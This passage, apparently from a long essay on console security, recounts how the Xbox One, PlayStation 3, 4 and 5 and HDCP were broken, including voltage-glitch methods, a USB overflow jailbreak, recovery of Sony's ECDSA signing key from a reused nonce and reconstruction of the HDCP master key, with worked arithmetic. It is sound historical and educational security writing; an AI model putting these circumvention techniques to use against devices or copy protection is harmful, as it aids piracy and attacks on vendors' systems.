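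Branscombe (2020), in *Azure's Hardware Security Feature Takes Cues from Xbox One*, reports that David Weston of Microsoft called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". Weston also compared the console's memory encryption to Microsoft's confidential computing service, which hides cloud customers' data from the machines' administrators. If the console detects someone manipulating its voltage, it can blow fuses that make it permanently unusable. Branscombe suggests that this would not suit a data centre, where an operator would prefer attestation to reveal that a machine is no longer trustworthy.

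### The boot ROM

All of this depends on the boot ROM. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a long blog summary that gets some things wrong, Chen regarded a bug there as the only software mistake Microsoft could not recover from. Microsoft wrote the code itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* gives the ROM's size as about 64 kilobytes, of which 19 kilobytes are executable code. The first Xbox had to fit its boot code into 512 bytes.

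The extra room held many defences against glitching, which had worked on the Xbox 360. The code checks two kinds of digital signature, and error-correcting bits protect every instruction that the processor fetches. The CyberSec Guru describes several others:

- The processor pauses 37 times for random periods while the boot ROM runs. About half of the roughly 300,000 instructions do nothing except make it harder to know when a particular step will happen.
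- At 13 checkpoints the code updates a running hash of the steps completed, and the console resets if a step is missing.
- A memory protection unit, a circuit that limits which addresses a program may use, divides memory into 12 regions. Code that reads from flash storage cannot reach the rest of the security processor's memory, even if someone takes it over.
- Microsoft turned off the status codes that would have shown how far the boot process had got.

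The boot ROM was also hard to read. A Hacker News commenter says that someone had to photograph the chip under an electron microscope and convert the pictures into code bit by bit, and that the code contained no bugs. An owner could still disturb the processor while it ran the code, but the first successful attacks on the console targeted other parts of the system.

### The software breaks of 2024

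In July 2024 hackers broke into the virtual machines that run apps and games. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024), a news page by some of those involved, gives the dates. On 9 July the group released an exploit for a game that ran scripts hidden in saved games. On 15 July Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, which used a flaw in the Windows kernel to take control of the virtual machine for apps.

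De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the developers said Collateral Damage was not a jailbreak. Microsoft already let owners control the same virtual machine in developer mode, an official setting for running their own software. Microsoft fixed the kernel flaw by mid-August, and withdrew and blacklisted the app the exploit had used to get started.

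The exploits were more useful for copying games. Hackers found that code running inside one game could open another game stored on the console, with its licence, and copy out the decrypted files. A firmware update blocked the first version of this method, apparently by letting the console open only one game at a time. The hackers then found that the running game could close its own files without crashing, which let the console open the second game. The new method worked until Microsoft released the firmware version that fixed the kernel flaw.

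One of the two developers of Collateral Damage later wrote on Hacker News that neither would call it a proper hack, because it left the host system intact. Neither had expected it to give access to decrypted games. According to another commenter, hobbyists took one of those games, a console edition of *Minecraft* that differs in many small ways from the PC version, and ran it on PCs with a program that lets Windows run Xbox One games. This avoided the ten-game rule, because playing the copy didn't require a modified console.

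### Two glitches in one start

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher who had worked on the original Xbox, started working on the Xbox One's boot ROM in early 2024. According to The CyberSec Guru, he had never glitched a chip before. He presented the result, which he named Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026.

The reset glitch that broke the Xbox 360 does not work on the Xbox One, which has no reset line to disturb and no means of slowing its processor. Gaasedelen glitched the supply voltage instead. He first measured small changes in the processor's power use and watched its traffic with the flash chip to find out what it was doing at each moment. An early glitch then made the processor skip the check that kept the status codes turned off, so the console again output codes showing its progress.

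Gaasedelen then looked for a point where the processor handled data that an owner could change. The boot ROM copies the header of the next boot loader from flash storage into the security processor's memory. During the copy, the processor's registers (small internal storage slots) hold pieces of that header. A glitch at the right moment stops the processor from restoring the registers' earlier contents, so it uses one of the owner's values as the address of its next instruction.

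The memory protection unit still confined the hijacked code to a small area of memory, so Gaasedelen needed another glitch earlier in the same boot, while the boot ROM was setting up the 12 protection regions in a loop. If that glitch succeeds, the processor leaves the loop early and never turns the protection on. The later glitch can then send the processor into the header, where the owner has replaced ordinary data with instructions. Those instructions change saved register values to gain the security processor's highest privilege level.

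Turning off memory protection changed the timing needed for the later glitch, so Gaasedelen had to search for the right timing again. The search took millions of automatic restarts and wore out several flash chips, which he replaced with a more durable industrial type.

Semiconductor Engineering estimates that each glitch succeeds about 1% of the time, so both should succeed in about one start in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). That rate applies to one set of timings, and finding a reliable set took millions of runs.

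If the console restarted four times a second and one attempt in 10,000 worked, Bliss would succeed about every 42 minutes on average. The CyberSec Guru reports that the finished attack takes between one and 30 minutes, so the console may restart faster than that, or the final timings may work more often.

### What Bliss opens

The hijack happens before the security processor has checked the next stage's signature or derived any later keys. In his demonstration, Gaasedelen used the processor's own cryptographic circuits to decrypt the following boot stages without reading out the keys. From there, an owner can decrypt, change and run every layer of software on the console, including the hypervisor and the games.

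Changing the keys between versions no longer helps, because a 2013 console's security processor must be able to decrypt any update, and the owner's code now takes control before that decryption begins. Microsoft also cannot update the boot ROM or change how the chip responds to a voltage drop, which is a physical property of the processor.

Microsoft can still limit what owners gain online from hacking the console. A Hacker News commenter points out that a hacked console could disguise its software but not that it is a 2013 model, so Microsoft's servers could treat that model differently.

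Bliss does not work on the later Xbox One S and X, as the fan site Pure Xbox notes. Weston listed glitch protection among the One X's features in 2018. The CyberSec Guru says Microsoft had turned on monitors for sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014, so some later consoles of the original model are probably safe too. Early consoles evidently lacked a working version of the protection that Weston described to Branscombe, since Gaasedelen could glitch them repeatedly. Newer models also divide the security work between two cores. Gaasedelen suspects that a glitch could disable the monitors too, but does not plan to try.

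For now an owner has to open the console, remove some parts and solder wires to it. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone could turn the method into a modchip. The parts would be cheap, so the cost to each owner could fall well below $600 on vulnerable consoles, even though Gaasedelen spent years on the research.

Gaasedelen says he did not do the work for piracy. The attack could help people repair old consoles. Microsoft paired each disc drive with its circuit board, which blocked the attacks with swapped or altered drives that had worked on the Xbox 360. The pairing also made a broken drive hard to replace. An owner who controlled the boot process could remove the pairing, or restore a console whose flash chip had failed.

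| Part of the console | Event | Date | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| App system, first public break | Collateral Damage | 15 July 2024 | 10 years 8 months |
| Games, first copy | Decrypted files taken off the console | July 2024 | 10 years 8 months |
| Boot ROM of early consoles, first public break | Bliss | March 2026 | Just over 12 years |
| Boot ROM of the One S and One X | None announced by March 2026 | | |

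### Why it lasted

People disagree about how much of this time was due to Microsoft's good engineering. Sceptics on Hacker News argue that few hackers had a reason to attack the console. Most of its games were also available on PC, often in better versions, so people could copy or preserve them there. One commenter could name only *Halo 5* and a few other games that pirates still lacked.

Developer mode removed another reason to hack the console by letting owners officially run emulators and home-made software, for a small fee at first and later for free. A commenter recalled a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate attempt to keep hobbyists from working with pirates. Steil had long argued for a similar approach.

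Hacker News users complained that developer mode required government identification, gave programs less memory than games received, and was unavailable on consoles that Microsoft had banned. Some hobbyists therefore still wanted to break the console's security completely.

Others in the discussion said that hackers had tried hard and failed. One, who claimed to have followed all sides for years, described strong interest in pirate communities. Another said that the people who broke the Xbox 360 had badly wanted to break its successor and "were just outgunned". Neither comment gives names or dates, and failed attempts leave little public evidence, so it is hard to check how much effort hackers put into breaking the console before 2024.

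The breaks are better evidence of good engineering. The 2024 exploits reached apps and games but not the host system, and the attack on the boot ROM needed two precisely timed glitches because researchers found no bug to use.

Voltage glitching was already an old technique in 2013, and Gaasedelen learned it and broke the boot ROM in about two years, which suggests that a determined attacker might have succeeded much earlier. But two years understates the total effort, since Gaasedelen had experience with console security and relied on someone reading the boot ROM from the silicon. He also drew on Chen's public explanation of the design and used AI tools extensively to build software copies of the boot process for testing. An attacker in 2014 would not have had Chen's talk or comparable AI tools.

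A console with strong protection and many exclusive games would help separate the two explanations. Hacker News users proposed Nintendo's Switch 2, whose security processor runs paired cores that compare results to catch glitches. One user predicted that the console would still be uncracked in 2035.

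## PlayStation 3, 4 and 5

The PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 with an official way for owners to run their own software, years before Microsoft added developer mode to the Xbox One. A menu option called OtherOS let them install Linux alongside Sony's system. For more than three years nobody publicly broke the console. A member of the hacking group fail0verflow, writing as marcansoft on Slashdot (2010) in December 2010, recalled that there had been "basically no knowledge" of it ten months earlier.

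### The isolated core

The PlayStation 3's Cell processor has one general-purpose core and several smaller cores for fast arithmetic. Each smaller core has 256 kilobytes of its own memory. It can switch to an isolated mode that closes 248 of those kilobytes to the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, and leaves eight open for passing data in and out.

Sony put the PlayStation 3's keys and signature checks in an isolated processor core. At a hacker congress in Berlin on 29 December 2010, bushing and colleagues from the group fail0verflow described how the console used them. A short program called metldr starts in the isolated core and brings in a loader. There are separate loaders for the hypervisor, the kernel of Sony's operating system and games, and each decrypts its software and checks the signature. The general-purpose core then runs the decrypted software without handling a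 key. Sony could update these loaders, but could not update or revoke metldr in consoles it had already sold.

Owners could install Linux, which replaced Sony's kernel and ran under the hypervisor's restrictions. For example, the hypervisor kept Linux from using the graphics processor, according to security engineer Nate Lawson's *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked* (2010). One Hacker News user, who had Linux on the console from the day of purchase, remembered it as fun but too slow and limited to be useful. Another commenter there thinks nobody would have had a motive to attack the hypervisor if Sony had let Linux use the graphics processor.

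### A pulse on the memory bus

On 22 January 2010 George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, announced that he had broken the PlayStation 3 after five weeks of work. *PlayStation 3 Hack Released Online* (itwbennett) quotes him describing his method as "very simple hardware cleverly applied, and some not so simple software". He published the code a few days later, and Hackaday covered it on 27 January in *PS3 exploit released* (2010).

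The software ran under Linux and targeted the table in which the hypervisor records what memory an operating system may use. Only the hypervisor may change this table. Hotz's program requested a block of memory and many table entries pointing to it, then released the block. While the hypervisor was deleting the entries, Hotz pressed a button on a small circuit board wired to the memory bus, and the board briefly held a line low. A deletion on its way to the memory chips at that moment never arrived, but the hypervisor continued as if it had.

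Linux now had a working entry for memory that the hypervisor treated as free. The program then requested new address spaces, each of which needs its own table, until the hypervisor placed one of those tables in the freed block. Linux could write to that table to give itself access to all of the machine's memory, including the hypervisor's.

A person can time this glitch by hand because the pulse only has to spoil one of many entry deletions. Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit*, which summarises Lawson's analysis, calls the attack quite difficult to defend against. The Xbox 360's hashes would probably have caught it, since a failed write would have left old data in memory with a new hash. The PlayStation 3 had no such check. PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* lists the glitch as impossible to patch, and credits two hackers with reproducing it in 2025 on the last model of the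 console with recent firmware.

The attack was of little practical use to most people. An owner had to open the console and attach wires, and still got no keys, because the isolated core remained inaccessible. The attack didn't let anyone play copied games either.

Sony left OtherOS out of the slimmer model it introduced in 2009, and a firmware update removed it from older consoles in April 2010. A Hacker News commenter says Sony removed it because Hotz's glitch depended on Linux. That fits the order of events for the older consoles but does not explain the slim model. Owners could keep Linux by refusing the update, but they lost access to Sony's online service. Angry hackers were among the results, according to bushing and colleagues.

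### The USB jailbreak

PSJailbreak, which went public in August 2010, was a USB stick that the owner plugged in while starting the console. Other people soon copied it in large numbers. The stick imitated a USB hub and simulated a series of devices being connected and disconnected. Every USB device sends the console a description of itself, which includes the description's length. One of the simulated devices gave a small length the first time and a much larger one later. The kernel then wrote past the space it had reserved, into a neighbouring record containing an address it would later jump to. This replaced the address with one leading to the stick's own code.

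The Xbox 360's hypervisor would probably have stopped the stick's code from running. The PlayStation 3's hypervisor marked memory as executable whenever the kernel requested it and took no part in deciding which code could run. The kernel did not separate code from data. According to bushing and colleagues, any ordinary kernel exploit was therefore enough to run code in the kernel.

Once owners controlled the kernel, they altered it to start games from the hard disk. This let people play copied games even though the hypervisor and the isolated core were intact. In *Stratégies de défense et d’attaque*, a French survey of console security, Renard and Benadjila (2015) complain that an earlier academic account of the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 attacks hardly connects them with the threats the designers had in mind. That connection matters here because Sony had protected its keys well, but pirates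 only needed a kernel that skipped some checks, and nothing more privileged than the kernel checked for such changes.

By then, the isolated core did little to keep Sony's programs secret either. It decrypted whatever the kernel gave it, so anyone controlling the kernel could feed in encrypted programs and collect the decrypted versions. Bliss makes much the same attack possible on the Xbox One.

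Sony fixed the USB bug with an update, but hackers reinstalled the old, vulnerable firmware. Sony's technicians used a service mode, unlocked by a special USB device that proved it held a secret key. Hackers extracted that key from consoles they already controlled and used it with a leaked Sony service program to downgrade the firmware. Unlike the Xbox 360, the PlayStation 3 had no fuses to prevent such downgrades. Meanwhile, fail0verflow wrote a program that loaded Linux in place of Sony's kernel, even on the slim model. Because Linux now ran where the game system normally did, it could use the 3D graphics that had been unavailable under OtherOS.

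### Inside the isolated core

fail0verflow still wanted the keys themselves, and found a way in through the list of revoked software. Before starting a program, a loader consulted this list to see whether Sony had withdrawn the program. The loader copied the list from open memory into the isolated core, and it took the length of the copy from a number in the list. An owner who controlled the rest of the machine could change the number. A list that was too long ran over the end of its space and into the loader's own code, which the isolated core then executed with the keys in reach.

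Sony could ship a corrected loader, but metldr would still accept the faulty one because its signature remained valid, and Sony's own specification provided no way to revoke it. According to bushing and colleagues, the chain of trust was therefore already broken in every PlayStation 3 sold. The first Xbox had the same problem with its old menu programs.

These were decryption keys, which let hackers read Sony's software but not sign software of their own. Sony kept the private signing keys, so no attack on the console should have revealed them.

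### Signing with a repeated number

Sony signed its software with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The signer has a private key *d*. To sign a program, the signer calculates its hash *h*, picks a fresh random number *k*, and derives a number *r* from *k* by multiplying a fixed point on the curve. The second half of the signature is

*s* = (*h* + *d r*) / *k*

All the arithmetic is modulo a large public prime *n*, so only the remainder after dividing by *n* matters. Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by it. Anyone can see *h*, *r* and *s*, while *k* and *d* are secret, so one signature gives one equation with two unknowns. Each further signature adds an equation but also a new *k*, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

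Sony used the same *k* again and again. Two signatures with the same *k* also have the same *r*, because *r* depends on nothing else that changes, so the repetition is visible to anyone who compares them:

*s*₁ = (*h*₁ + *d r*) / *k*

*s*₂ = (*h*₂ + *d r*) / *k*

Subtracting one from the other removes *d*, because the term *d r* is in both:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / *k*, so *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

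Putting *k* back into the equation for *s*₁ gives the private key:

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *h*₁) / *r*

A small example shows how little work this is. Take *n* = 101, where a real *n* has dozens of digits, and suppose two signatures share *r* = 15. The hashes are *h*₁ = 20 and *h*₂ = 55, and the other halves of the signatures are *s*₁ = 64 and *s*₂ = 69. Then

*k* = (20 − 55) / (64 − 69) = (−35) / (−5) = 7

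*d* = (64 × 7 − 20) / 15 = 428 / 15

Dividing 428 by 101 leaves a remainder of 24. The inverse of 15 modulo 101 is 27, because 15 × 27 = 405, which leaves 1. Multiplying 24 by 27 gives 648, which leaves 42, so *d* = 42. The signature *s*₂ gives the same answer, since 69 × 7 − 55 is also 428. Anyone who knows *d* can choose a new *k* and sign anything.

A reply in a newsgroup thread that Grieu (2011) started a few days after the talk quotes the observation that each of Sony's signing keys seemed to have its own fixed number. Two signatures made with the same key were therefore enough to recover that key. People have often misremembered the mistake. A reader commenting on a post by Schneier (2012) wrote that Sony had reused a random number when generating two unrelated keys, but the fault was in making signatures, not keys, as a Slashdot commenter had explained on the day of the talk.

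The console checked signatures correctly. The error was in software that ran at Sony, out of owners' reach, and it broke a protection that did not depend on hardware. Sony could use proper random numbers in new signatures, but that did not fix the signatures already on millions of discs and consoles. It could replace the matching public key in metldr only in consoles it had not yet built.

By the time this flaw was revealed, PlayStation 3 owners had been playing copied games for four months and fail0verflow already had code running in the isolated core. That makes it hard to accept the view of another reader of Schneier's post, who thought the console would have stayed secure for its whole life without the flaw. The private keys made the break permanent and more convenient, because owners could now install altered firmware that the console accepted as Sony's.

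### The lawsuit

fail0verflow explained the method without publishing the keys. Four days after the talk Hotz published the root key on his website, with a message for console makers: "if you want your next console to be secure, get in touch with me". SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported on 3 January that the key could sign any code so that it appeared to come from Sony.

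Sony sued in 2011. Orland writes in *Hacking group says it has found encryption keys* that the company accused members of fail0verflow of circumventing the console's security, that Hotz had worked out the key independently, and that the case was later settled. Because people had already copied the key, neither the suit nor the settlement could make it secret again.

The suit may have had some effect on later consoles. In a 2013 post, which Orland quotes, fail0verflow suggested that home-made software for closed consoles might no longer be appealing, partly because of "a very real threat of litigation". Its other reason was that far fewer hobbyists were interested than before, so pirates would be by far the main users of any break. The group continued its work, however, and in 2018 it was among several groups that found a flaw in the Nintendo Switch that Nintendo could not patch.

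### PlayStation 4

Sony released the PlayStation 4 in November 2013, and fail0verflow showed Linux running on one in a short talk at the same annual congress in December 2015. Hackers found bugs in the console's ordinary software, one firmware version at a time. It had no public failure comparable to the exposure of the PlayStation 3's signing keys.

An attack on the PlayStation 4 usually has two stages. *This is for the Pwners*, the French security company Synacktiv's account of its own attack, explains that attackers usually start with the web browser, because it is exposed to any page the owner opens. Synacktiv used a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, so an attacker can refill that memory with something else. The browser also placed its data at random addresses to frustrate such attacks, and Synacktiv could exploit the bug only because it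 found a weakness in the randomisation. The lack of debugging tools on a retail console made the work harder.

A browser has few privileges, so the second stage exploits a kernel bug. An owner who uses both bugs can run home-made programs or copied games while the chain of trust continues to work normally. Hacker News users call these attacks soft jailbreaks because they leave the firmware on the disk unaltered and the owner has to repeat them after each restart.

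Updates are also very effective against these attacks because both bugs have to exist in the firmware version the owner has. Sony can remove either one with new firmware, and once an owner installs it, the console can't return to the old version. In May 2025 hackers published Lapse, a kernel exploit that applies to PlayStation 4 firmware up to 12.02 and PlayStation 5 firmware up to 10.01. Wololo's *PS5/PS4 “Lapse” Kernel exploit released* (2025), from a site that follows console hacking, warned that the published version worked only on PlayStation 4 firmware 8.0x, since nobody had a way in through ordinary software on later versions. The owner of a PlayStation 4 Pro with firmware 12 asked in the comments how to jailbreak the console, which had the kernel bug but no known way to reach it.

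A software break on the PlayStation 4 costs each user almost nothing, but *N* in the earlier formula includes only people who have refused updates for months or years. They give up online play and any new game that requires recent firmware, which most owners won't do, so Sony can tolerate many breaks. Tony Chen's 2019 claim that nobody had cracked the PlayStation 4 either was true only if "cracked" means broken on current firmware, since owners of consoles with old firmware had been playing copied games since 2018.

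### The PlayStation 5 and the root keys of 2021

The PlayStation 5, on sale from November 2020, added a hypervisor that guards the kernel. Just under a year later, fail0verflow said it had obtained all of the console's symmetric root keys, in an announcement reproduced in TheSixthAxis' *Hackers claim they have the PS5 root key* (2021). The group said all of the keys could be obtained through software, including the root key unique to each console if one looked hard enough.

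fail0verflow showed a picture of what seemed to be decrypted firmware, and did not publish the keys or the exploit. On the same weekend another well-known hacker, theFlow0, posted a screenshot of a debugging menu that Sony normally enables only on developers' machines. theFlow0 had earned money from Sony's programme for reporting bugs and had no plans to disclose this one. At least two parties therefore seem to have had deep access to the PlayStation 5 within a year of its release, and ordinary owners gained nothing from either.

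Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone* described the keys as the first step towards custom firmware. Orland originally wrote in his article that hackers could use the same keys to sign home-made software so that the console would accept it, but he corrected this on 9 November.

### Reading firmware and signing it

The keys in fail0verflow's announcement are symmetric, meaning the same key both encrypts and decrypts. Sony encrypts the PlayStation 5's firmware with such a key so that outsiders cannot study it. Every console needs access to that key to start, so the key is always somewhere in hardware the owner holds.

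The private key that signs the firmware never leaves Sony, so an owner who extracts everything stored in the console, including the data in its fuses, still does not have it.

| | Key that decrypts firmware | Key that signs firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Inside the console | At the vendor |
| What it allows | Reading the firmware and searching it for bugs | Making firmware that the console accepts as the vendor's |
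| How outsiders got one from Sony | By extracting it from the PlayStation 3 and, by fail0verflow's account, the PlayStation 5 | By calculation, from the PlayStation 3's repeated number |

Someone with only the symmetric key can alter the firmware and re-encrypt it correctly, but the console will reject it after decrypting it because the signature no longer matches. On the first Xbox, the symmetric key was enough to take over the machine only because the check that should have followed decryption did not work.

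Hackers still find bugs much faster when they can read the firmware, and a bug in the right place lets them skip the signature check. Sony can tolerate a leaked decryption key because it mainly wants to control which programs run. If a vendor's product is the encrypted data itself, such as a film, the same leak exposes the whole product.

### The boot ROM keys of New Year's Eve

On 31 December 2025, keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM appeared online. Most reports of the leak drew on a single blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which called it an "unpatchable security nightmare" for Sony and said the hardware root of trust was "out in the wild". Wccftech's *Console Hacking Has Detonated an Explosive PlayStation 5 ROM Keys Leak Online* praised the post and repeated its main points, presenting the keys as a route to permanent jailbreaks and custom firmware.

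Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* was more careful and acknowledged that the keys might not be valid. It still mixed up the two uses, writing that the console relies on the keys to check that the boot loader is valid and that hackers could use them to decrypt it. TechSpot also treated them as keys for checking signatures. Insider Gaming confused the leak with a separate exploit that starts from the disc of an old *Star Wars* racing game, and reported the disc as the trigger for the leak.

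According to the blog, the keys appeared on a wiki for PlayStation hackers and on some private chat servers. Notebookcheck also cites the wiki. The wiki listed keys and key seeds, which are values that a chip combines with others to calculate its working keys. No paper or talk came with them.

Commenters on Hacker News quoted a hacker who wrote that the keys and seeds alone are not enough to take over a PlayStation 5. An attacker would also need values from the console's fuses and flash storage, or else a bug in the boot ROM, and finding either takes immense work. Photographing the fuses under a microscope would not help, because the chip stores them in scrambled form. The hacker is unnamed, so the claim can be judged only on its technical plausibility, but it agrees with how such chips generally work, and nobody in the discussion seriously rebutted it.

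In the thread *Sony PS5 ROM keys leaked* (gloxkiqcza, 2026), a commenter called bri3d said hackers could read the chip's low-level code because somebody had glitched the chip into a test mode that skips the secure start-up and loads code from outside. If so, the keys could have got out without a leak from Sony. Another user asked why Sony could not have stored spare keys in the chip and switched to one of them. The answer was that an attacker who can read one key out of the hardware can usually read the spares too. Giving each console different boot ROM keys would avoid a class break, but some of these keys are part of the chip's fixed silicon pattern, and a commenter thought it would be incredibly expensive to vary that from unit to unit.

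Sony can change the keys in future consoles, but the keys in those already sold will remain public, and the press coverage was right on this point. If fail0verflow's 2021 statement was accurate, some people had already been able to read the console's firmware for four years when the keys were posted, and the posting mainly allowed more people to do so.

### A desktop board with the same chip

Four days before the keys appeared, a researcher known as tihmstar gave a talk on the processor that secures the PlayStation 5's start-up. CCC's *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths* (2025), the official programme entry, dates the talk to 27 December. The published accounts do not connect it with the posting of the keys.

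tihmstar, in *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths*, explains that he wanted to play custom songs in *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, on a headset he had bought for his console. He began with the familiar route from browser to kernel. The hypervisor let the console run the kernel's code but not read it, so he had to attack blind. A kernel bug he had brought from elsewhere failed because Sony had locked down or removed the functions it needed. The game was also available only as a download and required the latest firmware, so other owners could not have used an attack on an old version.

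tihmstar turned to glitching, and saved money by practising on cheap desktop boards that use console chips with faulty graphics circuits. These chips include AMD's Platform Security Processor, the kind of security processor that the Xbox One also boots from. He reports at least six bugs there that AMD cannot patch and five working exploits for previously unknown flaws, and he reached the highest privilege level on the most secure core. Several of the bugs were in software, and he found them while preparing to glitch the chip.

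He warned that this was not a console hacking talk and that not every finding carries over to the console. However, *German security researchers have successfully bypassed the PS5’s security mechanisms* (King, Computer Media, 2026) reports that the vulnerabilities affect all PlayStation 5 models and that he had custom songs playing on a retail console. According to the programme entry, he had not yet achieved this. He may have done so between writing the entry and giving the talk, but even in the article's account he needed a jailbreak that was already public.

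### Old firmware again in 2026

The public jailbreaks of the PlayStation 5 have so far looked like those of the PlayStation 4. De Meo's *PlayStation 5 Has Been Jailbroken; Exploit Grants Access to Debug Settings* reported on the first, which came out in October 2022. The jailbreak began with a browser bug, worked only on firmware 4.03, and gave little more than access to the debugging menu and some control of the system. Sony had fixed the bug in later firmware before the jailbreak came out.

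Hypervisor breaks have also arrived late. In October 2024, a hacker called SpecterDev presented two exploits against the PS5's hypervisor at a hardware security conference. They apply to firmware versions 1 and 2, from roughly the console's first year. According to Wololo's *PS5* (2024), the release could copy out the kernel and decrypt programs on all of those versions, but it enabled homemade software only on version 2.50.

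By the summer of 2026 owners could install Linux on the PlayStation 5, again only with older firmware. In July an organisation run by Louis Rossmann, who campaigns for owners' rights over their devices, offered $15,000 to anyone who bypassed the hypervisor. Notebookcheck's *YouTuber offers $15K to bypass PS5 hypervisor* attributes the offer to Rossmann's wish for people to be able to use the console as they like, and notes that Sony was facing anger over its plan to stop making game discs in early 2028. The size of the bounty suggests that the boot ROM keys, public for more than six months, had not given anyone an easy way past the hypervisor on current firmware.

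| Console and measure | Event | Date | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3, first public break | Hotz's glitch | January 2010 | 3 years 2 months |
| PlayStation 3, usable break and copied games | USB jailbreak | August 2010 | 3 years 9 months |
| PlayStation 3, private signing keys | fail0verflow's talk | 29 December 2010 | 4 years 1 month |
| PlayStation 4, first public break | Linux demonstration | December 2015 | 2 years 1 month |
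| PlayStation 4, usable break and copied games, old firmware only | Browser and kernel exploits | 2018 | About 4 years |
| PlayStation 5, first public break, keys not released | fail0verflow's announcement | November 2021 | 12 months |
| PlayStation 5, usable break, firmware 4.03 only | Browser and kernel exploits | October 2022 | 1 year 11 months |
| PlayStation 5, hypervisor, firmware 1 and 2 only | SpecterDev's exploits | October 2024 | 3 years 11 months |
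| PlayStation 5, boot ROM keys published | Posting on a wiki | 31 December 2025 | 5 years 1 month |
| PlayStation 5, private signing keys | None announced by July 2026 | | |

For the PlayStation 4 and 5, these times are counted from when the console went on sale, but most owners had updated to safer firmware long before the dates in the table. The twelve months that bushing and colleagues give for the PlayStation 3 fit the interval between the September 2009 release of the slim model, which did not support Linux, and the USB jailbreak.

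## The HDCP master key

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. Without it, someone could copy a film from the cable and avoid whatever protects the disc and the player. Intel developed HDCP, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection introduced the first version in 2000, according to Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015). That complaint began a lawsuit over devices that remove the encryption. Disc players, consoles, set-top boxes and graphics cards send video with HDCP, and televisions, monitors and projectors receive it.

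HDCP also checks that the device at the other end is licensed, because licensed manufacturers promise to follow rules about handling the video. Any player must be able to check any television without help from the owner. The designers told researchers that they wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates. That ruled out the standard public-key cryptography of the time, so they used a scheme that needs little more than addition.

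Sony never put its signing key in a PlayStation 3, but hackers calculated it from the signatures that Sony made with it. Some of the same people had already recovered the HDCP master key in a similar way. That key never left the licensing authority, but they calculated it from the device keys that the authority had made with it.

### How two devices agree on a key

Every HDCP device has a 40-bit public number with exactly twenty 1s, and a private key made up of forty 56-bit numbers. When a player and a television connect, they exchange public numbers. The player adds up its own private numbers in the positions where the television's public number has a 1, and the television does the same with the player's public number. Both add modulo 2^56, keeping only the last 56 bits of the total. They get the same total, which becomes the secret that encrypts the video, without sending any private number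 over the cable.

The totals match because the authority makes all private keys from one secret 40-by-40 table, the master key. To make a device's private key, it adds together the rows of the table for which the device's public number has a 1 in the corresponding position.

A table of three rows and three columns, modulo 101, shows how this works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
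| Row 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The table is symmetric, so each row contains the same numbers as the matching column. Three devices get these keys:

| Device | Public number | Rows added | Private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | (7, 11, 11) |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 3 | (9, 13, 5) |
| C | (1, 0, 1) | 1 and 3 | (12, 6, 8) |

When A and B connect, A receives (0, 1, 1) and adds its second and third private numbers to get 11 + 11 = 22. B receives (1, 1, 0) and adds its first and second to get 9 + 13 = 22.

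Both have added up the same four entries of the table. A's private key already combines rows 1 and 2, and B's public number selects columns 2 and 3, which gives 2 + 7 + 9 + 4. B combines rows 2 and 3 and takes columns 1 and 2, which gives 2 + 9 + 7 + 4. In symbols, if *M* is the table and *v* a device's public number, the private key is *Mv*, and because *M* is symmetric

*v*_B · (*Mv*_A) = *v*_A · (*Mv*_B)

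The symmetric table is a simplification. 38C3's *The master key* (2024) explains that real players add rows and real screens add columns, so both sum the same 20 × 20 = 400 entries whether or not the table is symmetric.

### What pooled keys reveal

Suppose somebody has extracted the private keys of A, B and C. Adding A's public number to C's and subtracting B's gives (2, 0, 0). Doing the same with the private keys gives

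(7, 11, 11) + (12, 6, 8) − (9, 13, 5) = (10, 4, 14)

The authority made the private keys purely by adding, so this result must be the private key for (2, 0, 0), which is twice the first column of the table. Halving it gives the first column, (5, 2, 7). Subtracting that from A's private key leaves the second column, (2, 9, 4), and subtracting it from C's leaves the third, (7, 4, 1). The attacker now has the master key without having seen it, and can calculate the private key for any public number.

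Each HDCP device key reveals part of a shared secret, so extracting one exposes more than the device it came from. The secret is a table, and about forty different keys are enough to recover it, just as three would be enough for a table with three columns.

Forty devices' keys are often not quite enough to recover the master key, because solving the forty equations can require several halvings, and halving modulo a power of two leaves the top bit uncertain. For example, both 5 and 13 double to 10 modulo 16, since 26 − 16 = 10, whereas only 5 does modulo 101.

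Some of the uncertainty about the table is harmless. Adding 2^54 to every entry in one column leaves every player's key unchanged. A player's key is the sum of twenty rows, so its number for that column grows by 20 × 2^54 = 5 × 2^56, which is zero modulo 2^56. A screen whose public number selects the column has 2^54 added to all forty of its private numbers, but it adds up twenty of them, so its total does not change either. Many different tables therefore work equally well, and an attacker needs only one. Other uncertain entries give wrong totals with some devices if the attacker chooses the wrong values, and the attacker needs a few more keys to determine them.

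Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, generated 10,000 random sets of public numbers for each set size and counted how often a set was good enough to forge a key for every valid public number:

| Devices opened | Chance that their keys are enough |
|---|---|
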